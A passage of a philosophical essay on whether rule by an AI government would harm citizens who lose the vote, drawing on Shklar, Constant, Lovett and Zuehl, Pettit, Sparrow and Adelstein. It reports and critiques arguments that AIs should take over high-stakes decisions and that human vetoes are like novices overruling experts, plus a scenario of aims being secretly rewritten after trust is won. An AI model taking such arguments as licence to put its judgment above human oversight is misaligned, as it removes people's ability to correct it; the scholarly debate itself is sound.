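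Resident foreigners fit the status argument less well. A German who lives in Zurich can't vote in Swiss elections, but nobody infers that she is incapable of voting, and she can still vote in Germany. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter found that foreigners were more satisfied than citizens with how Swiss democracy works. Perhaps exclusion hurts less when the reason for it isn't insulting. But the German in Zurich still lives under laws that other people make, so she has less power than her neighbours however she feels about it. *Rhetorical Citizenship* (1992), a review of the book based on Shklar's lectures, criticises the book for ignoring foreigners. Some foreigners are more like the Swiss women. A man born in Switzerland whose neighbours voted against making him a citizen has good reason to feel insulted.

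Even a citizen who never votes can lose something if she loses the right to vote. González-Ricoy and Queralt give the example of an anarchist who despises elections. Without that right, she couldn't vote if she changed her mind. Spanish anarchists had long rejected elections, but in 1936, with the republic in danger, they voted in large numbers for the left-wing Popular Front and helped it win. Someone like Amy may never change her mind, and then she would lose little besides her standing. For people like her, the status argument is one of the few objections to P3 that don't depend on better policy.

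### When everybody loses the vote

In all of these cases, other people kept the vote. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become a leading campaigner against it, thought this mattered greatly. In *What the Black Man Wants*, a speech he gave in Boston in January 1865, he said that if he lived under a monarchy, where a few ruled and the many obeyed, "there would be no special stigma resting upon me." He would be in the same position as most people around him. But in a country founded on the idea of universal suffrage, excluding Black men would "brand us with the stigma of inferiority."

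An AI government that abolished elections would put everybody in the position of the king's subjects. The harm of having lower standing than others would mostly disappear, because nobody would have a vote that a neighbour lacked. Similarly, if the government in the scarf story stopped giving scarves to anyone, people might miss them for a while and then forget about them. Brennan might even welcome the change if people found it harder to revere an AI administrator than a president.

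González-Ricoy and Queralt deny that this kind of levelling down is possible. They argue that if John's society took the vote from all 100 people, somebody would still have to make the decisions, and everyone else would stand below that king or committee of experts. This is a good reply when the rulers are human, but it's less clear that it works when the ruler is an AI. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that only individual human beings can be one another's superiors and inferiors, which would mean that people ruled by an AI have no superior.

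That holds only if no human controls the AI. If a president or a company's directors could tell it what to do, they would be a ruling class, however impartial the system seemed. Lovett similarly argues that if generals or judges controlled elected officials instead of voters, citizens would be unequal to the generals or judges instead.

People may also compare themselves with foreigners or with their own past. James Otis, a Massachusetts pamphleteer, complained in 1764 that the American colonists had no representation in the British Parliament. He felt demeaned because Englishmen just like him had representatives and he didn't. As Shklar notes, he wasn't asking for more people to have the vote. People under an AI government might feel similarly demeaned if a neighbouring country still held elections. The first generation would also remember having the vote, unlike the subjects of an old monarchy.

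If the AI cared equally about everyone, abolishing elections would suggest that human beings in general weren't fit to govern themselves, but not that some people's interests mattered less than others'. Douglass thought that people judge their own possibilities largely by what others expect of them, so a people denied the vote would come to think less of itself. He was talking about a group denied the vote while others had it, but the effect may also occur when nobody has it. Children whose parents make every decision for them can grow up without confidence even if the parents treat them all alike.

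People would still lose just as much power, because they would live under laws they couldn't easily escape and had no way to change. It is less clear whether they would lose standing, because they would all be in the same position. Pettit's test of equal standing among citizens is whether they can look one another in the eye without any reason for fear or deference, and they might pass it. But he also describes an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out about politics and chooses to let her say what she likes, so she speaks only with his permission. If an AI can hold that kind of power, everyone could be in her position at once without any person ranking below another.

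## Sharing in self-government as part of a good life

People under an AI government might have no human superiors and no reason to fear one another, yet play no part in making their laws. Some philosophers think making laws together is itself part of a good life, apart from any clinics or respect it brings. If they are right, P3 is false for a reason that satisfaction surveys could easily miss.

### Lost in the multitude

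In *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, a lecture from 1819, the French politician Benjamin Constant tried to explain why the people of his time cared less about politics than the citizens of ancient republics. Those citizens voted on war and peace in the public square, judged their magistrates and sent some of them into exile. They had almost no freedom in private, and a Spartan musician couldn't even add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. But each citizen's will had real influence, and exercising it was "a vivid and repeated pleasure." Constant thought the modern voter was "lost in the multitude" and could hardly ever see the influence he had.

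Constant attributed this partly to the size of modern countries, where each citizen has a smaller share of power. He also pointed to slavery, since 20,000 Athenians could spend their days debating only because slaves did the work. Commerce, too, keeps modern people busy and gives them many other ways to be happy. According to Levy's *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns* (2019), the ancient idea of liberty inspired much of the ideology of the French Revolution, and Constant thought it was doomed in modern conditions.

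Constant's reasoning so far resembles the little-influence argument, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He expected those in power to offer to look after everyone's happiness, and he urged his audience to refuse. Modern people cared most about private freedom, he argued, but only political freedom could guarantee it, and giving up political freedom would be like living on the first floor and not caring whether the house stood on sand. He also pointed out that rich men hire stewards to run their estates but, unless they are idiots, keep a close watch on them.

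Benjamin Constant denied that happiness is all we should want, since anyone could be happy by lowering his desires far enough. He considered politics the most effective means of self-development because it makes farmers and tradesmen think about their country's most important affairs. His evidence was a stirring description of French voters at the polls. But voting every few years seems unlikely to develop a person more than a demanding job or raising a child does. And if politics is valuable only as a means to self-development, other means might replace it. Aristotle made the stronger claim that taking part in politics is itself part of the good life.

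### Bob and Amy

Brennan calls this the Civic Humanist Argument. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Flourishing, or living a full and good life, is valuable to each person.
2. Having and using the political liberties is part of flourishing.
3. Anything that is part of flourishing is highly valuable.
4. So the political liberties are highly valuable to each person.

Brennan thinks the second premise is true of some people and false of most. It is true of Bob, who was class president at school, became a town alderman and then a state senator, and now hopes to be governor. Without the right to run for office, he couldn't live the life he wants. But Amy, the pet groomer, wants to run her own business, and Brennan finds it both inaccurate and offensive to tell her that her life is stunted unless she takes part in politics. He suspects philosophers of generalising from their own tastes. Plato, for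 example, thought that philosophers should be kings, and Aristotle thought that philosophy was the highest form of life.

Brennan's examples show that people differ in how much they care about politics, but that doesn't quite settle whether politics is good for them. A man with no interest in friendship still seems to be missing something. So we have to decide whether politics is more like friendship or more like chess, which is good for people who enjoy it and no loss to those who don't. It looks more like chess, because most people without friends want some, while plenty of people who could take part in politics would rather not. Civic humanists can insist that Amy is worse off than she thinks, but then they are rejecting P2 as well as P3, because most citizens of democracies live much as she does.

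### Impact and influence

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin valued politics for a different reason. He wanted citizens to have as much scope as possible to extend their moral lives into it, so that someone who thinks capital punishment is wrong can do something about it. *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990) distinguishes two kinds of political power. A person's impact is the difference she can make on her own, by voting one way or the other. Her influence also includes the difference she makes by getting other people to vote or think as she does. Dana's vote had no impact on the bridge, but if she had talked 201 of the yes voters out of it, she would have stopped it.

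Even repressive governments can give citizens equal impact, in the sense that each vote counts the same. A government that bans a woman from publishing her opinions can still count her vote equally, and a one-party state can give every citizen one vote for the only party. In a large country, one vote also makes too little difference to serve a person's moral agency, and she does better to act on her convictions by arguing, writing or campaigning. According to Li (2022), Dworkin held in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that once a society has distributed resources fairly, equality gives its citizens no further claim to equal political power. Li disagrees and thinks egalitarians should support equal votes.

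Abolishing elections might weaken people's moral agency even if the government kept free speech. Dana influences the decision about the bridge by persuading neighbours who can vote. If they couldn't vote, only the ruler would be worth persuading. An AI ruler might listen to her more patiently than a minister would, and she might then have more influence than she has now, but only for as long as it chose to listen.

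Dworkin also thought that acting together can be more than the sum of what each person does. Currency traders who push up the price of the yen are each trading for themselves, but the members of an orchestra intend to play the symphony together, and each thinks she has succeeded only if the orchestra has. Dworkin wanted to understand democracy as being like the orchestra, mainly to show that constitutional limits on majorities can be democratic. The comparison can also help explain what a citizen might get out of voting.

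### Writing the laws together

Kolodny and others object that democracy can't give anyone autonomy, because autonomy is about one's own life. It is up to me whom I marry, but not whom we elect. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (2022), Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl reply that a person can be the author of something either alone or jointly with others. They start from the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of her own life. It is good to have a partner and a career that you chose, even if a lottery would have picked them just as well. If you decide on your own to paint your house blue, you are the sole author of its colour. If you and your partner decide on it and paint it together, you are joint authors, although neither of you controlled the result alone.

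Joint authorship requires a joint intention, which on their account has three parts. In Dana's town:

- Each yes voter aims for all of them together to get the bridge built.
- Each plans to do something towards it, in this case voting yes, and their plans fit together.
- Most of them would do their part only if they thought that enough others would do theirs for it to help.

If these attitudes lead to the bridge in the normal way, all 1,201 yes voters are its joint authors. Lovett and Zuehl apply the same idea to Social Security, the American public pension system. If many Democrats in 1932 meant to create it together by electing Franklin Roosevelt, and their votes led to the 1935 law, then those voters were joint authors of the law.

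Lovett and Zuehl argue that Dana helped cause the bridge to be built, even though it would have gone ahead without her. A vote for the winning side is one of the many causes of the victory, just as each atom in a brick helps to break the window. Authorship of a shared law can't require individual control, since two people who disagree can't both control it. But everyone who shares the intention can be a joint author.

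Constant's worry about size is harder to answer. Perhaps a citizen with one vote in 300 million is technically an author, but so slightly that it hardly matters. Lovett and Zuehl reply that her authorship doesn't shrink with her individual influence. On their view, she must have some influence, but beyond that her authorship depends on how much the intention she shares contributes to the law, and sharing it with millions of people makes it more powerful.

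If joint authorship of public decisions is part of a good life, we valued the single vote wrongly. We put the woman's vote on the hospital at 2 cents to her because it had a 1 in 50,000 chance of deciding the result. But if her side wins, she is a joint author of the result whether the margin is one vote or 100,000. So a person who alone lost the right to vote would lose something even in a lopsided election.

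If sharing a decision doesn't dilute authorship, it may seem fine to let the whole country vote on whom you marry. Lovett and Zuehl answer that you would often lose such a vote, and then you wouldn't be an author of the decision at all. Even when you won, you could easily have lost, and we want authorship of our own lives to be more secure than that.

The more serious doubt is how much joint authorship is worth when so many people share it. Lovett and Zuehl's most persuasive examples are a marriage and a jazz quartet, where people respond to one another and can hear or feel the difference the others make. Some of the value in these cases probably comes from love, skill and company. Lovett and Zuehl also describe a large marching band and a business with thousands of partners, but even those people rehearse or work together, while most voters never meet. Someone can agree that playing in the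 quartet is one of the best things in a clarinettist's life and still think that being one of 80 million joint authors of a tax law adds very little to anyone's life.

### Musicians, losers and people who stay at home

An orchestra is a good test of Lovett and Zuehl's view because no player controls the performance and the audience might not notice if one violinist stayed at home. A violinist who plays still seems to be an author of the music, which supports their view. If she only pretends to play, she isn't an author, because she contributes nothing. The case is less clear when a conductor makes all the decisions, and Lovett and Zuehl limit their claim to fairly egalitarian bands.

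Their army example explains why. When the US Army helped to liberate France, many privates presumably wanted France to be free as much as the generals did. But the privates couldn't have agreed to invade Belgium instead, because anyone who tried to organise that would have faced a court martial. Without decent alternatives, they weren't authors of the campaign, however much they approved of it. People who love a dictator but couldn't remove him aren't authors of what he does, for the same reason. An AI government that did exactly what its people wanted would not make them authors either, if they couldn't have made it do anything else.

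Voting is also less like playing in a quartet than Lovett and Zuehl's account requires. A clarinettist stops when the rest of the quartet does, but many loyal voters in safe districts vote for candidates they know will lose, so their voting doesn't depend on whether enough others join in. Lovett and Zuehl say that other accounts of joint intention would also serve their purpose. A looser account would include these voters, but it would also make authorship easier to achieve and perhaps less valuable.

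Lovett and Zuehl accept that the 800 people who voted against the bridge are not its authors, and that the losing side gets less of this good than the winning side. But most losers have won before, and laws from those years are still in force. People can also be authors of a policy's general shape when they lose on the details. Britons who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service may all want it to exist, and can be joint authors of its existence. Losers who support democracy can also be joint authors of the way their country makes decisions. This seems right for parties that take turns in office. A permanent minority gets much less, as Lovett and Zuehl admit, so it would also lose less of this good if elections ended, though it might still need its votes for protection.

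On this account, people who don't vote miss out on joint authorship, because it requires taking part and not just having the right to. Equal standing is different, because Amy has it as long as she could vote if she wanted to. If she never votes, then on this account an AI government that abolished elections would take from her only the chance to become an author. Most of the loss would fall on people who take part, especially those who were often on the winning side.

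### What voters know

Taking part may not be enough either. In *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, Lovett (2020) argues that many citizens, particularly Americans, know too little and think too badly about politics to get much autonomy from taking part. In 1954, most Americans polled couldn't name a single branch of their government, and in 1979 under a third knew that President Carter wanted to cut defence spending. To show why this matters, Lovett describes a graduate who chooses between banking and philosophy knowing only that one involves money and the other books. Her choice is not very autonomous, and following an astrologer's advice to go into banking wouldn't make it more so, even if banking happened to suit her.

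Bias has a similar effect. In an experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, people could choose which arguments about gun control to read. They mostly chose arguments for their own side, rated those arguments as stronger than other people did, and ended up with more extreme views. A belief someone reaches through biased reasoning isn't knowledge, even if it is true, so Lovett thinks it can't make her choice more autonomous.

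Politicians also supply many of the opinions that voters vote on. Besides Lenz's work on the 2000 election, Lovett cites an experiment in which David Broockman and Daniel Butler persuaded American state legislators to write to constituents who disagreed with them. The letters changed people's minds, and letters with more arguments worked no better than letters that simply stated the legislator's position. Lovett thinks politicians who change minds this way exploit people's irrationality, much as Iago exploits Othello's jealousy.

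Some of this is too strict. Arthur Lupia has criticized quizzes on political facts because someone may not need to name the branches of government to vote sensibly. Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. The average voter was about 10 percentage points away from that, compared with about 20 points if everyone had voted at random. So voters' ignorance matters a lot, but their votes are far from random.

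Lovett also distrusts voters who save time by following a party they trust, because the other party's voters do the same and each side thinks the other ends up wrong. But a patient who follows her doctor's advice also relies on someone who could be mistaken, and we usually still think the operation was her choice. The comparison isn't perfect, since the patient will often find out whether the treatment worked, while a voter may never learn whether her party's pension reform was a good idea. Lovett himself says that ignorance and manipulation reduce autonomy by degrees, so his evidence supports the view that most voters are weak authors of their laws, rather than not authors at all.

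### Little to lose, or something to win

If Americans have little joint authorship now, they seem to have little to lose by handing decisions to others. Lovett partly accepts this. He writes that letting a central bank set interest rates doesn't make citizens more autonomous, but if their shortcomings already deprive them of autonomy, they have one less reason to keep the decision for themselves. He adds that equality may still be a reason to keep it. He was writing about human experts, but the reasoning applies equally well to AI systems.

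In *Democratic Failures and the Ethics of Democracy* (2024), Lovett calls the United States a failed democracy by the standards of equality and self-rule. He concludes that its citizens have no moral obligation to obey its laws. His remedies include voting only in referendums and handing parts of policy to unelected experts.

In *Beyond Deliberative Democracy*, the political theorist Simone Chambers (2025) admires how Lovett's book combines philosophy with evidence but objects to its conclusion. She would expect democratic failures to spur people to reform their institutions. If they instead release citizens from democratic norms, as Lovett argues, a citizen may lie about her opponents, which makes the failures worse. Chambers also points out that philosophers often defend democracy as good in itself so that the defence won't depend on how well democracy works. Lovett shows that this defence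 depends on the facts too, because elections that don't give people equality or self-rule lack the value that comes from having them.

The same facts can support keeping elections. Suppose, with invented figures, that full joint authorship would be worth 100 points to a citizen and she now gets 10. Abolishing elections would take away those 10 points and her chance of getting more. If she has a one in five chance of reaching 60 points later in life and otherwise stays at 10, her expected loss is 20 points rather than 10. The little-influence argument compares life under an AI government only with life now, so it leaves out how democracy might change.

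How much sharing in self-government adds to a good life depends on whether citizens could do it much better than they do now. Lovett and Zuehl think small communities are often better placed to govern themselves, because they have fewer disagreements and their members may know more and take part more. An AI that could explain a tax bill to anyone who asked might also make voters better informed, though it could just as easily steer their opinions. Nobody knows whether most people would use such help, and many may not care enough. But if a government ended elections for good, there would be no way to find out.

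### Good for the person?

Joint authorship could be valuable without making anyone's life better. A rare species may be worth preserving even if nobody benefits from it, and a man who secretly gives a kidney to a stranger may do something admirable that leaves him worse off. P3 is only about welfare, so joint authorship counts against it only if it is good for the people who share in it.

Lovett says your life goes better when the things that matter to you come from intentions you share. He and Zuehl reject the idea that the autonomy belongs to "The People," a group with a will of its own, partly because it would then be unclear what any single citizen gains. But they rely mostly on examples, and the examples don't always suggest that people benefit. Suppose a majority votes for a cruel law against a minority, and the law passes. It would be odd to tell one of these voters that her life has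 gone better because she helped to make it. Lovett and Zuehl are open to the idea that authorship is good only when people use it well enough. That avoids the odd result, but it also makes authorship look more like a matter of moral credit and blame than of benefit. Belonging to a people that acts together can also be a burden. Dworkin observed that many Germans born after the Second World War feel responsible for what their country did.

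As with Norrin's elections, the answer depends on the theory of welfare. Hedonists count only how sharing in self-government feels, and Constant's modern voter hardly feels it. An objective list theory could include it, but its defenders would need to explain why it is worth having for people like Amy, who never miss it. A hybrid theory may be the most plausible. On that theory, P3 would be wrong about Bob, and about a retired teacher who has canvassed for the same party for forty years, but roughly right about their less interested neighbours.

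The philosopher Richard Arneson rejects this whole approach. In a 2003 article, he defended the kind of view that Chambers summarises as valuing democracy if and only if it makes our lives better and solves pressing problems. On this view, if another form of government did this better, we should prefer it.

Lovett and Zuehl reply with the case of a competent and benevolent dictator who prevents famine, keeps the peace and respects everyone's rights. Something still seems to be missing, so they conclude that democracy must be good for more than its results. An instrumentalist such as Arneson can answer that we find it hard to imagine such a dictator properly because we know what dictators are usually like. We may be reacting to the risk that he will change or die, just as some people refuse the experience machine for fear that it will break down. We may also dislike the inequality between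 him and everyone else, which Lovett and Zuehl count as a separate problem.

Instrumentalists can think that votes are important. Constant's warning about the house on sand was instrumental, since he valued political freedom as a protection for everything else. Someone who agrees with Arneson would not object in principle to an AI government, but would still want to keep elections until there was good reason to think the AI would continue to govern well without them.

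## Whether a good AI government would leave anyone worse off

Suppose we had good reason to trust an AI ruler. It governs more justly and competently than any parliament has, nobody can bribe it, and everyone is at least as rich, healthy and safe as they were under elections. These assumptions are generous, and they set aside whether such a government would stay good, but they let us ask what people would lose if they lost only their political say.

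### Three ways to bring AI into politics

AI could change politics without replacing voters. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman sorts the proposals by what they assume democracy is for.

Some people would add AI to elected government. In 2018, a chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency. The physicist César Hidalgo wants to give each citizen a personal bot that learns her views and negotiates laws with other citizens' bots. Lechterman doubts that a chatbot could do a politician's job, much of which is striking compromises, managing staff and sitting on committees. AI agents can now do far more than the simple chatbots he had in mind, so this doubt may not last. He also points out that politicians can call on expertise that most voters lack, so they do more than process other people's preferences.

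A second group of proposals would infer citizens' wishes from data. In the "data democracy" that Jamie Susskind imagines, a central system learns what people want from their travel, shopping, searches and metabolic rates. But people's behavior doesn't always show what they want from a government. A man who scrolls on his phone until two in the morning may not want policies that encourage him to scroll more. Some preferences are also cruel or ignorant, and a system that only measures them gives people no chance to revise them through argument. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* adds that even if an AI identified citizens' judgments correctly, nothing would ensure that those judgments came from informed debate between equals.

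Algocracy, or rule by AI, is the most radical option. Lechterman's algocrat reads everything from Confucius to restaurant menus and then governs by its own judgment about justice and the common good. It knows what people want and decides for itself when their wishes should count.

Suppose the residents of Dana's town come to hate the toll on the bridge. If they have an elected council that uses AI, they can vote the council out. In a data democracy, the system detects their anger and drops the toll, so they keep their collective influence even though they never decide anything. Such a system might even give ordinary people more influence than they have now, if it counted a cleaner's wishes as much as a donor's. Under algocracy, the toll stays if the AI calculates that it does more good than harm.

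### Results, equality and authorship

If elections matter only for their results, a ruler that gets better results should replace them. Lechterman thinks that anyone who holds this view consistently must accept that handing power to AI would be a moral obligation once we could solve problems such as bias and hacking.

An AI government might also preserve equality. Lechterman observes that an algocrat would not live among us and collect social privileges as a dictator does. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, still holds that people can rank below only other people. Kolodny wrote in an earlier book, in a line Pettit quotes, that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people." An AI government might contain no people for its subjects to rank below.

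This holds only if nobody steers the AI. Kolodny thinks unequal power is less objectionable when it is limited, easy to escape or accountable to the people under it. If twelve engineers knew a password for changing the AI's aims, their power would be none of these.

Under an AI government, people would no longer make their laws together, and Lechterman describes a related loss. If people don't shape their country's policies themselves, they may feel alienated from their society, however just it is. They would be like a family whose house a designer has furnished better than they could have, on condition that they never move a chair. Lechterman doesn't know how much this loss matters, and thinks many people might accept it in exchange for much less injustice.

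Citizens of democracies live under many laws that their grandparents' generation passed. Few of them feel alienated by this, but they can change those laws. If a majority voted to hand power to an AI and could later take it back, those voters might even count as joint authors of the new system. But if the decision were irreversible, their grandchildren would have no say in it.

### The kindly master

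The ancient Romans' standard example of a person who isn't free was a slave whose kind and gullible master let him do almost anything he liked. He wasn't free, in their view, because he could do these things only with his master's permission, though he would be quite free if freedom only meant that nobody interferes with you. Pettit gives a political parallel in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, a Persuasion podcast interview. In the 1760s, the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared that it had the right to tax them whenever it wished. The colonists saved money but, like the slave, were still under someone else's power.

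Pettit defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty), deceiving her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In his view, only an agent can dominate her, and only through power over her basic liberties, such as speaking freely or moving house. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve its goals in varied circumstances, guided by how it represents those circumstances. He has people and organisations in mind, but an AI that ran a country would surely be an agent by this definition.

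Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue against creating such an AI. He starts with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. A kind owner may let a dog go anywhere in the house, but can end that freedom at any time. Sparrow thinks a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us isn't enough, because it could still harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it couldn't act against our interests. But if its designers fixed its motives permanently, it might be stuck with a mistaken idea of what our interests are.

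Elected governments also have enormous power over people. Pettit thinks citizens can avoid domination if they share control of the government fairly equally, through elections, courts and protest. His test is whether people who dislike a decision have good reason to see it as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will. Suppose the government builds a prison behind Dana's house. If the system passes the test, she can be annoyed about the prison without concluding that she lives at somebody's mercy.

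An algocracy could do quite well here. Its constitution could allow people to emigrate and require it to treat like cases alike, and the AI would have no relatives to favor. But within those limits, the AI alone would choose the laws. Dana could be confident that it bore her no ill will, but she would also know that if it had, nobody could have stopped it from acting on that ill will.

A legal right to overrule the AI might not help much, because citizens might never know when to use it. People accept independent central banks partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligent AI is different because it would be far more capable than the people overseeing it. On this view, the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, and redesigning institutions doesn't remove it.

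### Does a power that nobody uses matter?

Kolodny thinks the idea of domination mixes the worry that somebody will invade your life with the worry that you rank below somebody. A Roman slave has reason to worry about both, since even a kind master may die or sell him, and everyone in Rome ranks him below his master. Citizens under a reliably good AI that nobody steered would face almost no risk of invasion and would have no human superior. Their only remaining complaint would be that the AI could treat them badly. Pettit reports that Kolodny doubts this matters, because it concerns a merely possible world. Kolodny also argues that if possibilities like this made people unfree, nobody could ever be free, since everyone else could always band together against any one person.

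Pettit replies that power an agent already has is different from power an agent might come to have. Your neighbours might form a mob, but until they do, no mob has power over you. He also denies that people who jointly check their government could just as easily turn on one of their own. The rules of the road, for example, let drivers cooperate to avoid collisions but give them no shared plan for attacking cyclists. This seems a good answer to the point about neighbours. But an AI ruler would actually have power over people, and Pettit still has to show why that is bad for them if the AI will certainly never abuse it.

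A tenant whose landlord could evict her at a month's notice, but is fond of her and never will, would probably still pay something for a secure lease, mostly in case he dies or sells. If she knew for certain that neither he nor his heirs would ever evict her, she might still pay a little so that her home didn't depend on anybody's goodwill, though some tenants would pay nothing. The amount she would pay in that case is a rough measure of how much worse off domination by a perfectly good AI would leave her.

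In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) doubts that we should want to be entirely free of such a master. He points out that if Sparrow's argument is sound, we have equal reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere in our lives and we could never overthrow him. People who would like there to be a God should therefore reject one of the argument's premises. Others may accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God, and guessed that his problem with "cosmic authority" wasn't rare.

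Luck also imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. It would be better to have an AI that could stop us than one that couldn't. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to step in for the right reasons, and compares this to parents' power over their children. His example shows that domination can be worth accepting, though he grants that we would lose some freedom. Unlike children, who grow up, citizens under a permanent AI government would also never get to take charge themselves.

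It is also unclear whether domination harms a person's welfare or only wrongs her. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Pettit and Frank Lovett (not Adam Lovett, who wrote about joint authorship) note that most defenders of non-domination value it for the sake of wellbeing. Others, such as Rainer Forst, base it on moral duty.

The case that domination lowers wellbeing is clearest when it changes how people behave. As *Digital Domination* (2025) points out, a slave will adjust what he does to suit his master even if the master never intervenes. People ruled by an AI that read everything might choose what to write or study to please it. But if they knew it was good and would leave them alone, they would have no reason to do so. In that case, whoever gave the AI this power over adults who hadn't agreed to it seems more to have wronged them than to have made their lives worse. That is a serious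 objection to algocracy, but it is compatible with P3, which is only about how well people's lives go.

### The case for handing over

Some people think it would be worse to leave humans in charge. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most of the world's high-stakes decisions. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

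He thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim at virtue, whereas evolution didn't. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change. He wants them to keep thinking about ethics and sometimes change their minds, rather than preserve today's values. Nearly every past society did something monstrous that it considered normal, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception.

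Adelstein sets demanding conditions. Before the hand-off, there should be:

- strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims
- evidence that they are good at moral philosophy
- a willingness in the AIs to revise their values
- stable preferences, which he thinks current AIs lack
- enough intelligence for the decisions they would take over
- a good record in smaller jobs, such as running a company

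AIs could instead advise people, who would still make the decisions. Adelstein replies that people often ignore moral advice and even their own moral conclusions. Many who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. Adelstein also compares a human veto over an AI with better judgment to a beginner overruling the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

He also doubts that losing the vote matters much. We already hand decisions to representatives and don't let children vote, and he finds it plausible that political participation is valuable only as a means. But his argument depends mostly on how many digital minds there may one day be. If computers can host conscious minds, those minds may come to vastly outnumber humans. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human. Humans might neglect them as they have neglected animals, so a better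 decision-maker could benefit billions of beings for each person who lost a say.

This argument is quite different from the little-influence argument. Someone could accept this one and still believe that P3 is false, because the benefits to everyone else might justify a real loss to humans. The comparison with representatives is weak, since voters can dismiss a representative, though Adelstein would ideally make an early hand-off reversible. He also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. If people on Earth still voted about clinics, schools and bridges, they would keep nearly everything that makes a political say valuable to them.

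Without that compromise, the future that Adelstein thinks best for all beings may not be best for voters. He expects the most important corrections to be the ones that people resist most. An AI government might, for instance, abolish livestock farming although most people wanted it to continue. The AI could be right, but many people would get less of what they want.

Critics also doubt that anyone could tell when the AIs were ready. Philosophers still disagree about basic moral questions, so there are no agreed answers to check an AI's ethics against. In a Forethought podcast, Adelstein and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed training AIs to weigh evidence in different ways and seeing whether they reached the same conclusions. Moorhouse was sceptical that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires. Agreement would be some evidence that the AIs were right, but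 they may all have learned the same mistakes from the same books.

A reader of the Forethought newsletter raised what is probably the most serious objection. Companies and governments can rewrite an AI's whole mind, which they can't do to a human politician. They could build a virtuous AI, wait for everyone to trust it with power, and then change its aims. Adelstein replied that an AI under a company's influence presumably wouldn't be virtuous, but this doesn't address the worry that its aims could be changed later. His essay makes a better suggestion, to hand over power only if AIs from several competing companies agree on the plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. The reader thought the conspirators would then just have to capture a few more AIs.

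Another reader thought that most people already have no political power and could still have more control over their own lives under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius." This is almost the little-influence argument. A third quoted the ancient Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on the marsh pheasant, which walks ten steps for a bite of food and a hundred for a drink, but doesn't want to live in a cage, even if its keeper treats it like a king. These two readers may disagree only about whether an AI government would be a cage, which it wouldn't be if it let people run their own lives.

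### Government that people can't follow

An AI government could be good even if the people living under it didn't understand how it worked. The philosopher John Danaher raised this worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). His term "algocracy" includes systems in which algorithms process the data and human officials still sign the decisions. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can, to some extent, understand how they are made and take part. As algorithms improve, people may become less able to do either. The government might then make better decisions but have a weaker claim to people's obedience. Danaher considers resisting such systems or finding ways to accommodate them, and doubts that either would fully work.

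Most citizens couldn't explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but an economist can publish an article arguing that the bank is wrong, other economists can reply, and voters can decide whom to trust. If no human could follow an AI's reasoning, no expert could write that kind of criticism for voters to consider.

A clear explanation of an AI government's decisions might not be enough. Andrew Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed." He thinks people want others to recognise them as having a voice that counts, and that nobody can get this recognition from an algorithm. Perhaps they could get it from one another, if an AI government left them juries, clubs and town meetings.

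Sorota also describes how the Dutch government used automated systems to police welfare benefits and falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. The scandal helped bring down the government in 2021. Those systems were bad, so we can learn little from them about a good AI. A better test is a case where a woman applies to open a bakery and is refused because of a forecast with thousands of variables. Even if the refusal is correct, she can't tell what to change before she applies again. A correct decision can therefore still make people worse off if they can't understand it. An AI that cared about her would take this into account and often choose simpler rules. Danaher's worry about legitimacy would remain, but it concerns the AI's right to rule rather than her welfare.

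### What people say they want

In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in several countries whether they would replace some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. According to Lechterman, 51% of Europeans were in favour, as were more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. ChatGPT had not been released, so most respondents were probably relying on films and headlines for their idea of AI. They may also have been unhappy with their politicians, and many might have supported replacing some of them with people from another profession, such as nurses.

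In the Collective Intelligence Project's more recent survey, by contrast, hardly anyone wanted an AI to decide community matters for them. The two surveys had different respondents, but also different questions. An AI with a few seats would still sit among elected members, and voters could presumably take the seats away, so someone can support that idea and oppose algocracy.

In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr asked people in the United Kingdom about the use of AI in taxation, welfare and policing. Stressing that AI made government more efficient raised trust but made people feel they had less control. Also stressing that people might be unable to understand AI decisions, challenge them or take the power back sharply reduced both trust and the feeling of control. So good results may win support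 for an AI government before people have thought about what they are giving up. But the experiment measured reactions to descriptions, and people who had lived with such a system for ten years might feel differently.

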